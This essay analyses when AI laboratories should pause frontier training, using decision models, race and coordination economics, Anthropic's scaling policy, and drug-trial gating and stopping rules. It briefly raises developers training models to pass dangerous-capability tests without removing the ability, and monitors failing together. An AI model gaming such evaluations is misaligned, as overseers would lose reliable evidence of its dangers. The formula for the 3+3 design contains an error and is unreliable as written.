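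Other models estimate how much risk the benefits of AI can justify. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) compares faster economic growth with the chance of human extinction. The acceptable risk depends heavily on what people would gain. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, reports Jones's finding that if AI also halved mortality, the acceptable existential risk would rise from 4% to 25% or more. In the running example, doubling the gain would similarly raise the break-even probability from 9.1% to about 17%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also calculates an acceptable level of existential risk and concludes that society spends far too little on reducing that risk. But its framework cannot calculate the best rate of growth, so a laboratory could not use it to choose how long to pause.

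Even if a risk is worth taking, it may be better to wait. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an extension of Jones's model published on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the decision to pause. In August 2025, its author found that a coding error had produced some suboptimal pause lengths. With the corrected code, pausing is optimal under some assumptions. Executives should be wary of a model whose results on pausing can change with its numerical method.

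The strongest recent case for speed is philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which counts only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He argues that even a high probability of catastrophe can be worth accepting, because everyone alive will eventually die without radical medical progress, and some die during each year of delay. Haggstrom, a 58-year-old critic, is among the people whose interests Bostrom counts, but fears dying in an AI catastrophe before 65 and calls the position "abhorrent" under present circumstances.

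Extinction is a much greater loss if future generations also count, while a few years of delay would harm those generations comparatively little. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the analysis leaves out this perspective and that a full judgment would have to include other important factors.

Even on Bostrom's assumptions, the best plan often includes a pause. The abstract of his paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), recommends moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. A late pause lets researchers study the model they are worried about, but the laboratory would first have to train that model and then keep it contained during the study. The plan therefore least suits a laboratory whose leaders think the model could do serious damage before its release.

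## What delay costs when rivals keep training

The delay cost is everything a laboratory loses by waiting, including idle hardware, later benefits and ground lost to rivals. In the running example it has been 10 so far, which would suit a laboratory with no close competitor. If rivals keep training, the laboratory may also lose customers, staff and influence over how the industry handles safety. Suppose these losses raise the delay cost to 50. If p is the probability of the bad case, pausing to test is now worth

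$$90(1-p) - 200p - 50 = 40 - 290p$$

| Delay cost | Pausing to test is best if the risk is | Value to the optimist (2%) | Value to the pessimist (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% to 27.6% | 74.2 | −7 |
| 30 | 4.9% to 20.7% | 54.2 | −27 |
| 50 | 7.4% to 13.8% | 34.2 | −47 |
| 64 | never | 20.2 | −61 |

As the delay cost rises, the range of probabilities that favour a pause shrinks from both ends, and it vanishes at a cost of about 64. At a cost of 50, the decision again depends on the averaging rule. Pausing is worth about 15 at the logarithmic average of 8.6%, which makes it the best option, but about −6 at the linear average of 16%, so the laboratory should stop instead. Even a perfect test is worth only 20 to the optimist, so no improvement in the test would persuade the optimist to pause. A perfect test is worth 70 to the pessimist, who would accept the delay to get it. Minimax regret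 still selects the pause at any delay cost below 81, even though above 64 no single probability makes pausing the best choice.

This calculation counts a rival only as a drawback of stopping and leaves out the harm that the rival's own model might do. That harm affects the decision if the laboratory's choice makes it more or less likely. If stopping raised the chance that a rival would cause the loss of 1,000 by five percentage points, stopping would be worth −50, and the break-even probability would rise from 9.1% to 13.6%. If stopping persuaded the rival to stop too, and lowered that chance by five points, the break-even probability would fall to 4.5%. Competition can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for stopping, depending on how the rival responds.

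### How rivals shorten or lengthen the wait

Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed in 1985 that the fear of coming second can destroy the value of waiting. In their model, two companies choose when to adopt a new technology that is getting cheaper. Each would like to wait for a lower price, but whoever adopts first earns more until the other follows. If one company planned to adopt on its ideal date, the other could gain by adopting just before. This pre-emption, as economists call it, makes the first adoption so early that going first is worth no more than going second. Steven Grenadier found in 2002 that as competitors are added, the premium over cost that an investor should wait for shrinks quickly, until companies invest at close to break-even.

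Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, adapts Fudenberg and Tirole's framework to research. Two companies can each pay a fixed cost to start looking for the same discovery, and only the first to succeed gets the patent. The patent's value rises and falls randomly, and once a company starts, its chance of success per unit of time is constant. A company with no rival should wait, as in McDonald and Siegel's model, until the expected value of the research reaches some multiple of its cost, which is 2 in the textbook case. If starting first guaranteed the patent, two identical companies would start as soon as the expected value exceeded the cost, reducing the multiple to 1.

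In Weeds's model, however, starting first gives a company only a head start, and two patterns can result. In one, a company starts early for fear that its rival will start first, and the rival follows later. In the other, both wait longer than a company with no rival would. One company's start makes waiting less valuable to the other, which then responds sooner, so a company that expects a quick response gains little by going first and can do better by postponing the race. Weeds compares this to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end.

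A laboratory has a selfish reason to delay a large training run if it expects rivals to respond with their own, but only while nobody has started. Once companies are training at full speed, one that slows down alone can't count on the others to do the same.

### Paying for safety with speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between teams developing AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that each team in their model has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which determines its chance of avoiding disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the technology first. A disaster reduces everyone's payoff to zero.

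Suppose one team has a capability of 1 and its rival 0.7. If the rival abandons all precautions, the leader can win only if its safety level is below 0.3, the size of its lead. If the teams are evenly matched, neither can take any precautions without risking defeat, unless they trust each other to hold back. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger. They also found that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind realizes it could win by cutting corners.

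A rival can also make the size of a catastrophe irrelevant to the decision. Suppose a rival will soon train a similar model whatever the laboratory does, and that the two models would cause the same catastrophe in the same circumstances. The pessimist now expects stopping to be worth −300 and continuing −230. Continuing is better by 70, and would still be better by 70 if the loss were 10,000, because the loss counts equally against both choices. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly concludes that players may race however large the shared catastrophe would be.

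The result changes if the two models would fail independently. The laboratory's own run would then raise the pessimist's total chance of catastrophe from 30% to 51%. Those 21 points add an expected loss of 210, more than twice the largest possible gain, so the pessimist should stop. Executives who argue that someone else will build the model anyway should therefore explain why their own run would add little to the total risk.

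### When rivals might stop too

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination is so hard.

In one model, two companies keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop for good, and every advance at the frontier risks ending both companies' profits. If the risk is low, each company continues whatever the other does. If it is high enough, each prefers to stop, but only if the other also stops. At some point, a company would stop even if continuing would put it ahead of a rival that had stopped. For example, it would be better off stopping if another month of development would raise all its future profits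 by 2% but carry a 3% chance of ending them. When companies can see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes past this point, because the first to stop knows that the other will see it and stop too.

Both companies may race until there is a disaster if news of a stop travels slowly, or if each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, because a company also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increased the danger, but in their model teams choose a level of safety once and can't respond to each other. Knowing a rival's capability can encourage a team to take less care over safety, while seeing the rival stop can make it safe to stop too.

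Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can pause and resume AI development. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the companies face a risk of disaster whenever the more capable company gets ahead of it. Suppose racing raises both companies' profits by 10% a year, safety research can keep up with development at half speed, and the risk is constant once the companies get ahead. Both companies then do better by keeping to half speed if racing would carry a risk above 5% a year. That is a very high risk for society, but the companies tolerate it because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the companies also cared about harm to others.

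Two companies may fail to restrain themselves even when both would benefit from it. The paper mainly studies outcomes in which companies respond to current capabilities and the state of safety research. Among these, racing is the only stable outcome when risk is low, and pacing is the only stable outcome when risk is high. At intermediate risk both are stable, so expectations can decide which happens. Faster safety research and more patient companies favour pacing. Hidden internal models make pacing harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices. A laboratory that wants rivals to match its pause should make the pause easy for outsiders to verify.

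The companies in these models coordinate by watching each other, without an explicit agreement. An explicit agreement to pause could break American antitrust law, which restricts how competitors can agree to limit what they produce. Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026).

### Learning from a rival's failure

A laboratory that waits may learn from what happens to rivals that don't. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) measured this kind of learning among drug companies, using clinical development projects from 1997 to 2014. Krieger tested whether companies with projects in phase II, usually the first major test of whether a drug works, became more likely to abandon them after a competitor dropped a related project. Krieger compared projects before and after such news with projects that had received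 none, adjusting for project age because projects are more likely to end at some ages than others.

A competitor's failure could leave a larger share of the market for everyone else, which is a reason to continue, but it may also reveal a problem with a technology the companies share.

| The competitor's failed project | Change in the rate at which companies ended their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same technology, any market | +23% |
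| Same technology, same market | more than doubled |
| Same technology, different market | +18% |
| Different technology, same market | no effect on average |

The warning therefore usually outweighed the commercial opportunity. The failure of a different technology in the same market made companies more likely to continue only when there were few competitors. Krieger estimates that without this learning, companies would have run phase II trials for 1,683 more project-quarters (3.7%), and that the learning redirected more than $2 billion of research spending.

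Frontier laboratories use similar methods, so a laboratory that pauses should learn a lot from a rival's trouble with, say, a new form of reinforcement learning. This adds to the value of a pause, but I would not count on it much, for two reasons. Krieger chose to study the drug industry partly because its companies disclose failures promptly and publicly, whereas an AI laboratory may keep a failed safety test to itself. Also, a laboratory that waits for a rival's model to fail may be harmed by the failure, whereas a failed drug trial does little harm to competing companies.

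The prospect of learning from rivals can also be a reason to proceed rather than wait. Krieger's results suggest that companies are more willing to start risky projects when others are testing the same technology, because they can use a competitor's failure to decide when to quit. Companies reacted less to competitors' failures when their own projects were in the final stage of trials. A laboratory near the end of a training run might likewise pay too little attention to a rival's accident, so its leaders could decide in advance which accidents elsewhere would make them stop.

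### China, defence and the value of six weeks

In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei called Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks "very substantial". He explained that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models.

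Lifland estimates that the same delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay holds up one pretraining run while the rest of Anthropic's research continues. If Lifland is right, the delay does little for safety, but Anthropic also loses very little of its lead in those capabilities. It could still lose customers to a rival that releases a better model first. An executive who dismisses a short pause as too brief to reduce the danger can't consistently claim that it would lose the race, unless the race is mainly for customers.

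Amodei opposes a general halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he doesn't think competition with China rules out slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports his argument that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also hopes to start a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's safety practices attract recruits and customers and other companies copy them. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also draws others into a race to superintelligence, and that the safety gains don't justify this if even the best current safety practices are inadequate.

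RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, uses illustrative numbers to argue against stopping alone. If a laboratory thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if it gets there first, but only 60% if anyone else does, stopping would make a good outcome less likely if nobody followed. But if a general slowdown would raise the chance to 95%, stopping would be the better choice for a laboratory with more than a 57% chance of starting one. Laboratories also have an incentive to overestimate how much safer they are than everyone else. If the gap were only five points (80% against 75%), any chance above 25% of starting a general slowdown would be enough.

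Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Pachocki says people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, protect against rogue agents in real time and invent new protective measures. But he adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

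The case for continuing training to improve defences is strongest when attackers will soon have better models than defenders. It is much weaker when the new model is itself the threat, because a model that its developers can't control is unreliable for defence. Defenders can also keep using their existing models during a pause. A laboratory that cites defence as a reason to continue should be able to name the attacks that its current models can't stop and estimate when someone else will be able to carry them out.

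The AI Futures Project wants an immediate pause partly to show China that America is serious about a deal. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland says companies should resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing, while America tries to slow China by other means. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If China slowed by half as much, six weeks of American delay would reduce America's lead by only three weeks.

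Opponents of a pause often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this description. It argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to race. If that is right, restraint can be in a country's own interest. The AI Futures Project's plan still depends on the uncertain judgment that a pause would make China more willing to negotiate rather than more eager to catch up. Its fallback limits the damage if that judgment is wrong, provided that America notices in time.

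### A commitment that depends on the lead

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, one commitment to delay depends on how far ahead the company is. Before version 3 took effect in February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports another justification for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

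The clause about the company's lead is in an appendix to version 3.4, which took effect in July and was still listed by Anthropic as current in December. It applies when Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Until it does, it will delay developing and deploying models as necessary, but only while it believes its lead is significant. The commitment can therefore end because a rival catches up, even if the risk remains.

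A second clause applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the model's risks are contained. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly copy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

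The first clause resembles the leader's strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which is to advance a certain distance beyond the state of safety research and then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. In that model, companies that draw level can both pause. Anthropic's policy, however, doesn't promise to delay when a rival with weak safeguards is close behind or level, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The policy does say that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the clauses don't cover. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other developers pose similar risks anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

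The clause about Anthropic's lead may rarely apply. Anthropic would need clear evidence about competitors' unreleased models, and Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The policy also doesn't define a "significant" lead, so executives who disagree about whether to pause could instead disagree about whether the lead is significant. A stricter promise might not be more reliable, though. Anthropic had one until February, and dropped it when it came to think rivals might not hold themselves to the same standard.

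## How drug developers commit in stages and stop early

Drug developers base their commitments on evidence they produce themselves, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay depends on facts about its rivals that it may never learn. Drug developers pay for one stage of testing at a time. Each stage ends at a gate, where work stops unless evidence specified in advance justifies the next stage. Companies have put thousands of drugs through these gates, so there is a long record of how staged commitment works and fails.

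### What each phase costs and how many drugs survive it

Researchers first test a drug candidate in cells and animals. Before a company in the United States can give it to people, an ethics board must approve the trial, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 30 days to review the plan and can block it. Phase I tests the drug's safety in a small group, usually healthy volunteers. In phase II, patients with the disease take the drug, and researchers look for signs that it works. Phase III repeats that test in much larger groups. After each phase, the company decides whether to pay for the next one. The FDA can halt a trial at any time, and it decides whether the company may sell the drug.

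Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated what each stage costs, using databases of trial contracts that companies negotiated between 2000 and 2018. The older pass rates in this table are also theirs. The newer ones come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

| Stage | People per trial | Months | Cost per drug ($ million) | Pass rate, older estimate | Pass rate, 2014–2023 |
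|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells and animals | – | 31 | 11.8 | 68% | – |
| Phase I | 51 | 28 | 7.1 | 60% | 47% |
| Phase II | 235 | 34 | 21.0 | 36% | 28% |
| Phase III | 630 | 38 | 89.3 | 66% | 55% |
| FDA review | – | 16 | 2.6 | 88% | 92% |

According to the newer figures, 6.7% of the drugs that enter phase I reach the market. Clinical trials cost about $7 million in total for a drug that fails in phase I and about $117 million for one that fails in phase III. Researchers at Tufts University estimated costs about three times as high, and KEI, an advocacy group, reproduces their figures to criticize them. In both sets of figures, phase III costs at least ten times as much as phase I.

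We can use the older figures to work out what a gate saves. Suppose 100 drugs enter phase II, at a total cost of $2.1 billion. The phase stops 64 of them, which avoids $5.7 billion in phase III trials, for a net saving of about $3.6 billion. In general, a test saves money if the share of projects it stops is larger than the ratio of its cost to the cost of the next stage. That ratio is about 24% here. This calculation leaves out the good drugs that the test wrongly stops and the two years or more that it adds to development.

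Even with these gates, most of the spending goes to drugs that fail. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that developing a drug costs $172.7 million on average, or $515.8 million when they include the cost of failed drugs.

Unlike drug development, a training run starts with its expensive stage, pretraining, so a laboratory has already spent much of the money by the time it has a finished pretrained model to test. The closest equivalent of a cheap phase I is a small-scale version of the model. Later gates can still be worthwhile because they mainly avoid possible harm, which in the running example is a loss of 1,000, far more than any test costs.

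A gate's pass rate doesn't show how well the gate works. Norstella reports that phase I success fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in recent years, partly because companies now look for early biological signs that a drug works and drop it if they find none. That change alone should have raised success rates in later phases, but those have fallen too. Norstella mainly blames harder diseases and more competition.

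*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes the opposite pattern. Drugs that small companies developed with the help of AI passed phase I 75% of the time and did about as well in phase II as comparable drugs. The phase I pass rate was therefore probably not just the result of weaker drugs getting through, although the sample is small and success rates across the industry did not change. An AI laboratory could judge its own early checks in the same way, by recording how often a model that passed a check later turned out to have the problem the check was meant to detect.

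### AstraZeneca's five questions

Between 2005 and 2010, AstraZeneca brought more drugs into late-stage trials than the industry average, but they failed there more often, according to BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018). The company's early reviews were passing too many weak drugs, which would have looked like productivity until the late results came in. In 2011 it reorganized its decisions around the 5R framework. Before moving a drug forward, its scientists must show that they have the right target (a part of the body's chemistry that drives the disease), the right tissue (enough of the drug gets there), the right safety, the right patients and the right commercial potential. AstraZeneca also tried to build a culture that rewards people for finding out the truth about a drug.

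The share of AstraZeneca's drug candidates that made it to the end of phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* compares this with an industry average of 6%.

AstraZeneca's higher success rate can't all be attributed to the framework, because the company's portfolio changed too. Bio-IT World's *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (2014) reports that the company's early development portfolio had become significantly smaller and emphasized understanding the biology over volume. A company that works on fewer drugs can keep the most promising ones, which would raise its success rate even if its gates were no better. BioCentury adds that the results cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, so they provide little evidence of how the framework would perform with unfamiliar biology.

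The timing also makes the framework's effect hard to judge. By Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, a drug takes almost six years to get from the start of phase I to an application for approval. Most of the drugs that finished phase III by 2016 must have entered trials before the framework existed, though it may have influenced later decisions about them. AstraZeneca also introduced the framework after an unusually bad period, so some recovery was likely anyway. Such a recovery could hardly explain a success rate three times the industry average, so better decisions probably contributed, but nobody can say how much.

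Bio-IT World quotes AstraZeneca's review of its failures, which describes drug candidates that all failed "owing to the same preclinical toxicology finding". Candidates that share a flaw can fail together, and so can an AI laboratory's safeguards if they all depend on, say, one monitoring model.

### Taking the decision away from a drug's advocates

Eli Lilly tried a more radical change in 2001, when it designed Chorus, a small, separate unit that takes drugs only as far as proof of concept. At that point, small trials have shown that a drug is likely to work and has no obvious serious side effects. Chorus staff then recommend continuing or stopping. Harvard Business Review's *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (2008) explains how the unit keeps staff from becoming advocates for their drugs. Nobody at Chorus follows a drug into later stages, each person works on several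 drugs at once, and outside companies and experts do most of the work. Staff judge an experiment by how much it would change the estimated chance of launching the drug, whether up or down.

Lilly had been working for three years on a drug for psychosis, which the article calls X32, when brain scans showed that little of it reached the central nervous system. The team argued that tiny amounts might be enough and kept going. Two years later, managers gave X32 to Chorus, which took seven months to show that the drug did nothing for patients. Chorus also revived 4AB, which Lilly had abandoned before testing it in people because similar molecules affected vision. Chorus ran several small trials and found signs of a benefit and no visual problems, so Lilly resumed development.

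Gates alone might not have stopped X32. Harvard Business Review describes a chemicals company whose failure rate did not improve after it introduced staged decisions, rigorous reviews and strict deadlines, because skilled advocates always found the numbers they needed to pass a review. Results improved when the company recruited different kinds of people for the early and late stages. This is only an anecdote about an unnamed company, but it suggests that a gate works poorly when a project's advocates supply the evidence.

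Estimates of Chorus's benefits vary. According to Harvard Business Review, it worked almost twice as fast as Lilly's standard process, for less than a third of the cost. Lilly's claim in Pharmafile's *Lilly hails progress new R&D approaches* is more modest, with decisions about 12 months earlier at about half the cost of the industry's usual approach. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder, 2016) estimates that Chorus was 3 to 10 times as productive as Lilly's traditional model. Better success in phase II offered the greatest potential for improvement. *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* (Owens, Raddad and colleagues, 2015) also reports substantial savings in time and cost.

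None of these comparisons is a fair experiment, because Lilly did not assign drugs to Chorus at random. *Open innovation and external sources of innovation* says that Lilly set up the unit for riskier drugs with less proven targets. That should have lowered Chorus's success rate, but it may also have made the unit look faster, since a drug that clearly doesn't work can be quick to reject. Drug Discovery News' *Chorus hits high notes for Lilly* reports that only five of the first 25 molecules merited further study, and quotes an analyst who doubted that structural changes would make Lilly's research more productive. Lilly's own research group was "skeptical about the program, even anxious", according to Longman in *Lilly's Chorus Experiment*.

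Separation also delays successful drugs when a company waits for proof of concept before preparing to make them in bulk. Harvard Business Review recommends a separate early unit when only 20% to 40% of projects should survive it and the later stage costs 5 to 50 times as much. A laboratory usually expects a training run to produce a usable model, so by this rule a separate unit would be a poor way to save money. The better argument for a separate unit is that a single wrong decision could be catastrophic, which even the optimist in the running example accepts.

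### Dose escalation and the TGN1412 trial

The closest parallel to scaling up a model is phase I, which generally involves giving escalating doses to a small number of healthy volunteers, according to *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung*. Just as an AI laboratory doesn't know at what scale a model becomes dangerous, drug researchers don't know at what dose a new drug becomes harmful. They start with a low dose, wait for the results, and raise the dose only if the harm stays within a limit they set beforehand.

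Cancer trials, which enroll patients instead of healthy volunteers, often use a simple version called the 3+3 design. Three patients receive a dose. If none has a severe reaction, the next three receive a higher dose. If one does, three more receive the same dose, and the trial moves up only if all three of them are unharmed. If two or more patients at any dose have severe reactions, escalation stops. When a dose causes a severe reaction in a fraction q of patients, the chance that it passes is

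$$(1-q)^3 + 3q(1-q)^2 \times (1-q)^3$$

A dose that severely harms 10% of patients passes about 91% of the time. One that harms 30% passes about half the time, and one that harms 50% still passes about 17% of the time. These groups are too small to show that a dose is safe, so the design protects patients mainly by limiting how many receive a harmful dose.

A 2006 London trial showed what can happen without that protection. The company TeGenero had made TGN1412, an antibody that acted on the immune system. On March 13, staff at a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital gave it to six healthy volunteers, minutes apart. That left too little time to see how the first volunteer reacted before dosing the others. All six suffered multiple organ failure and nearly died. The Royal Statistical Society (2007) describes the consequences as severe and in some cases long-term.

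The trial's protocol had specified that everyone would receive the drug within two hours. Britain's medicines regulator defended this, saying it appeared reasonable because the safety margin was large, according to *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*. The volunteers had received about one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. A working group of the Academy of Medical Sciences disagreed, saying researchers would usually treat one patient and then observe them for a suitable period.

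The academy had the better argument. Staff treat one person first because the estimate of a safe dose might be wrong, so that estimate can't justify skipping the precaution. If staff had waited after the first dose, the drug would probably have injured one person instead of six. An AI laboratory would make the regulator's mistake if it gave a thousand copies of its next model internet access on the first day because it had forecast that the model would be weak.

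The British government asked a group of experts under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to investigate. The group's final report made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). For new, potentially riskier drugs, the group recommended giving the first dose to one person and waiting long enough for any reaction to develop before treating anyone else (CORDIS, *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). It also recommended that regulators be able to consult outside experts, and that researchers calculate the starting dose from a wider range of evidence (PharmaTimes, *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*). Researchers could, for example, begin with the lowest dose likely to have any effect, instead of working down from the highest dose that did not harm animals. The group wanted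 companies and regulators to share information about bad reactions so that companies could learn from each other's accidents.

Such rules work only if news of a reaction reaches the people giving the next dose. In Rennes, France, in January 2016, a volunteer in another drug's first trial in people fell ill and went to hospital one evening. Staff gave the other volunteers in his group their next dose the following morning. The first man died, and several others became seriously ill. A laboratory that expands its AI agents' access in stages needs a way to stop the next stage automatically while a report is under investigation.

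### Looking at the results before the end

Phase III trials can last years, so researchers check the results along the way. These interim analyses can spare patients a harmful or useless treatment, but they also make it easier to mistake chance for a real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if a worthless drug would produce one at least that extreme no more than 5% of the time. If they check five times at evenly spaced points, and stop as soon as a result meets that standard, they will wrongly find a difference for about 14% of worthless drugs. This happens because the results drift up and down by chance, and each check is another opportunity to see an extreme one. Five independent checks would raise the figure to 23%, but interim checks share much of their data.

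Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a popular solution in 1979, which demands much stronger evidence early on. Let Z be the difference between the treated and untreated groups, divided by its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). At check k out of K, the trial stops if

$$|Z_k| \ge C\sqrt{\frac{K}{k}}$$

For five checks, setting C to about 2.04 keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

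| Check | Share of data collected | Z needed to stop | Chance of this at that check if the drug is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

A trial with a single analysis at the end would need a Z of 1.96, so allowing early stopping makes the final threshold only slightly stricter.

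Laboratories face a similar problem when they test a model repeatedly. The test in the running example raises an alarm for 80% of bad models and 10% of good ones. Suppose a laboratory can run it up to five times at one checkpoint, at no cost and with independent errors. The outcome depends heavily on how the laboratory combines the results.

| Rule | Good models stopped | Bad models let through | Value to the optimist (2%) | Value to the pessimist (30%) |
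|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 10% | 20% | 84.2 | 3 |
| Stop at any alarm in five tests | 41% | 0.03% | 57.9 | 41.2 |
| Continue after any clear result in five tests | 0.001% | 67% | 84.6 | −131.7 |
| Stop if two or more of five tests raise alarms | 8% | 0.7% | 89.9 | 62.3 |

Retesting until the model passes would let through two thirds of bad models. Yet the optimist slightly prefers this to a single test, because the optimist's beliefs imply that most alarms are false. So an optimist who asks for "just one more test" after an alarm may be sincere. Both leaders do best with two alarms out of five among these four rules. Requiring three alarms would be better for the optimist (about 96) but worse for the pessimist (about 52), so they have to agree on the rule and the number of tests before seeing any results.

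### Stopping for futility and for harm

Researchers may also stop a trial because it is unlikely to succeed. To decide, they calculate its conditional power, the chance that the final result will be significant, given the data so far and an assumption about the patients still to come. In a trial with one final analysis, the chance of showing a benefit is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{Z\sqrt{t} + \theta(1-t) - 1.96}{\sqrt{1-t}}\right)$$

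Here t is the share of the data collected, and θ is the average value of Z at the end of such a trial if the assumption is correct. Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed variable with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 falls below x.

Suppose researchers designed a trial to have a 90% chance of detecting the benefit they hoped for. Halfway through, Z is a disappointing 0.5. If the remaining patients respond like the earlier ones, θ is about 0.71 and the trial has a 4% chance of success. If they respond as the researchers hoped, θ is about 3.24 and the chance is 51%. Unless the trial's rules already specify which assumption to use, a skeptic could argue for stopping and an advocate for continuing from the same data. Cytel, which sells software for designing trials, says AstraZeneca estimated the chance of an eventual "go" decision in this way from preclinical studies through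 phase II.

Trials usually require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. If a trial stops too early for benefit, doctors may prescribe a weak drug for years, but stopping for harm doesn't require near-certainty that the drug is killing patients. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that doctors were already prescribing after heart attacks because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which can be fatal. In 1989 it stopped giving patients two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. In that part of the trial, 63 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 in a placebo group of almost the same size.

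The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, so a trial that measured only heartbeats would have made them look successful. A laboratory risks the same error if it assumes that a model is safer because it refuses harmful requests more often. As in drug trials, stopping should require less evidence than continuing. In the running example, the laboratory should stop once the probability of the bad case exceeds 9.1%, which is far short of proof.

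### Who looks at the interim results

In many large trials, an independent data monitoring committee does the interim analysis. Its members are usually doctors and at least one statistician, with no financial stake in the drug. They can see which patients received which treatment, while the company and the doctors running the trial cannot. A written charter sets out when they will meet and which results would lead them to recommend stopping. The committee can depart from its statistical boundaries if other evidence justifies it, for example when deaths rise but a related measure improves. It normally only advises the company, which makes the formal decision.

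The FDA requires these committees only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot give consent. Companies voluntarily set them up for many other trials, partly because people who see promising early results might change how they run the trial or treat patients. An AI laboratory has a similar reason to keep some results from the team training a model. Engineers who know exactly which dangerous-capability tests the model failed may adjust the training until it passes them, without removing the underlying ability. Secrecy is harder in an AI laboratory, though, because the engineers can try the model themselves.

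### Where the parallel breaks down

Drug companies usually stop a project because the drug doesn't work, which would rarely be the reason to pause training a frontier model. Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder cite an analysis of failures in phases II and III that attributed 56% to a lack of effectiveness and 28% to safety problems. Stopping work on an ineffective drug saves the company money, whereas an AI laboratory would usually be considering a pause because its model works very well, and would give up revenue by stopping. The drug industry's high failure rates are therefore good evidence that companies can learn to drop projects with little commercial future, but not that they will stop when doing so is expensive.

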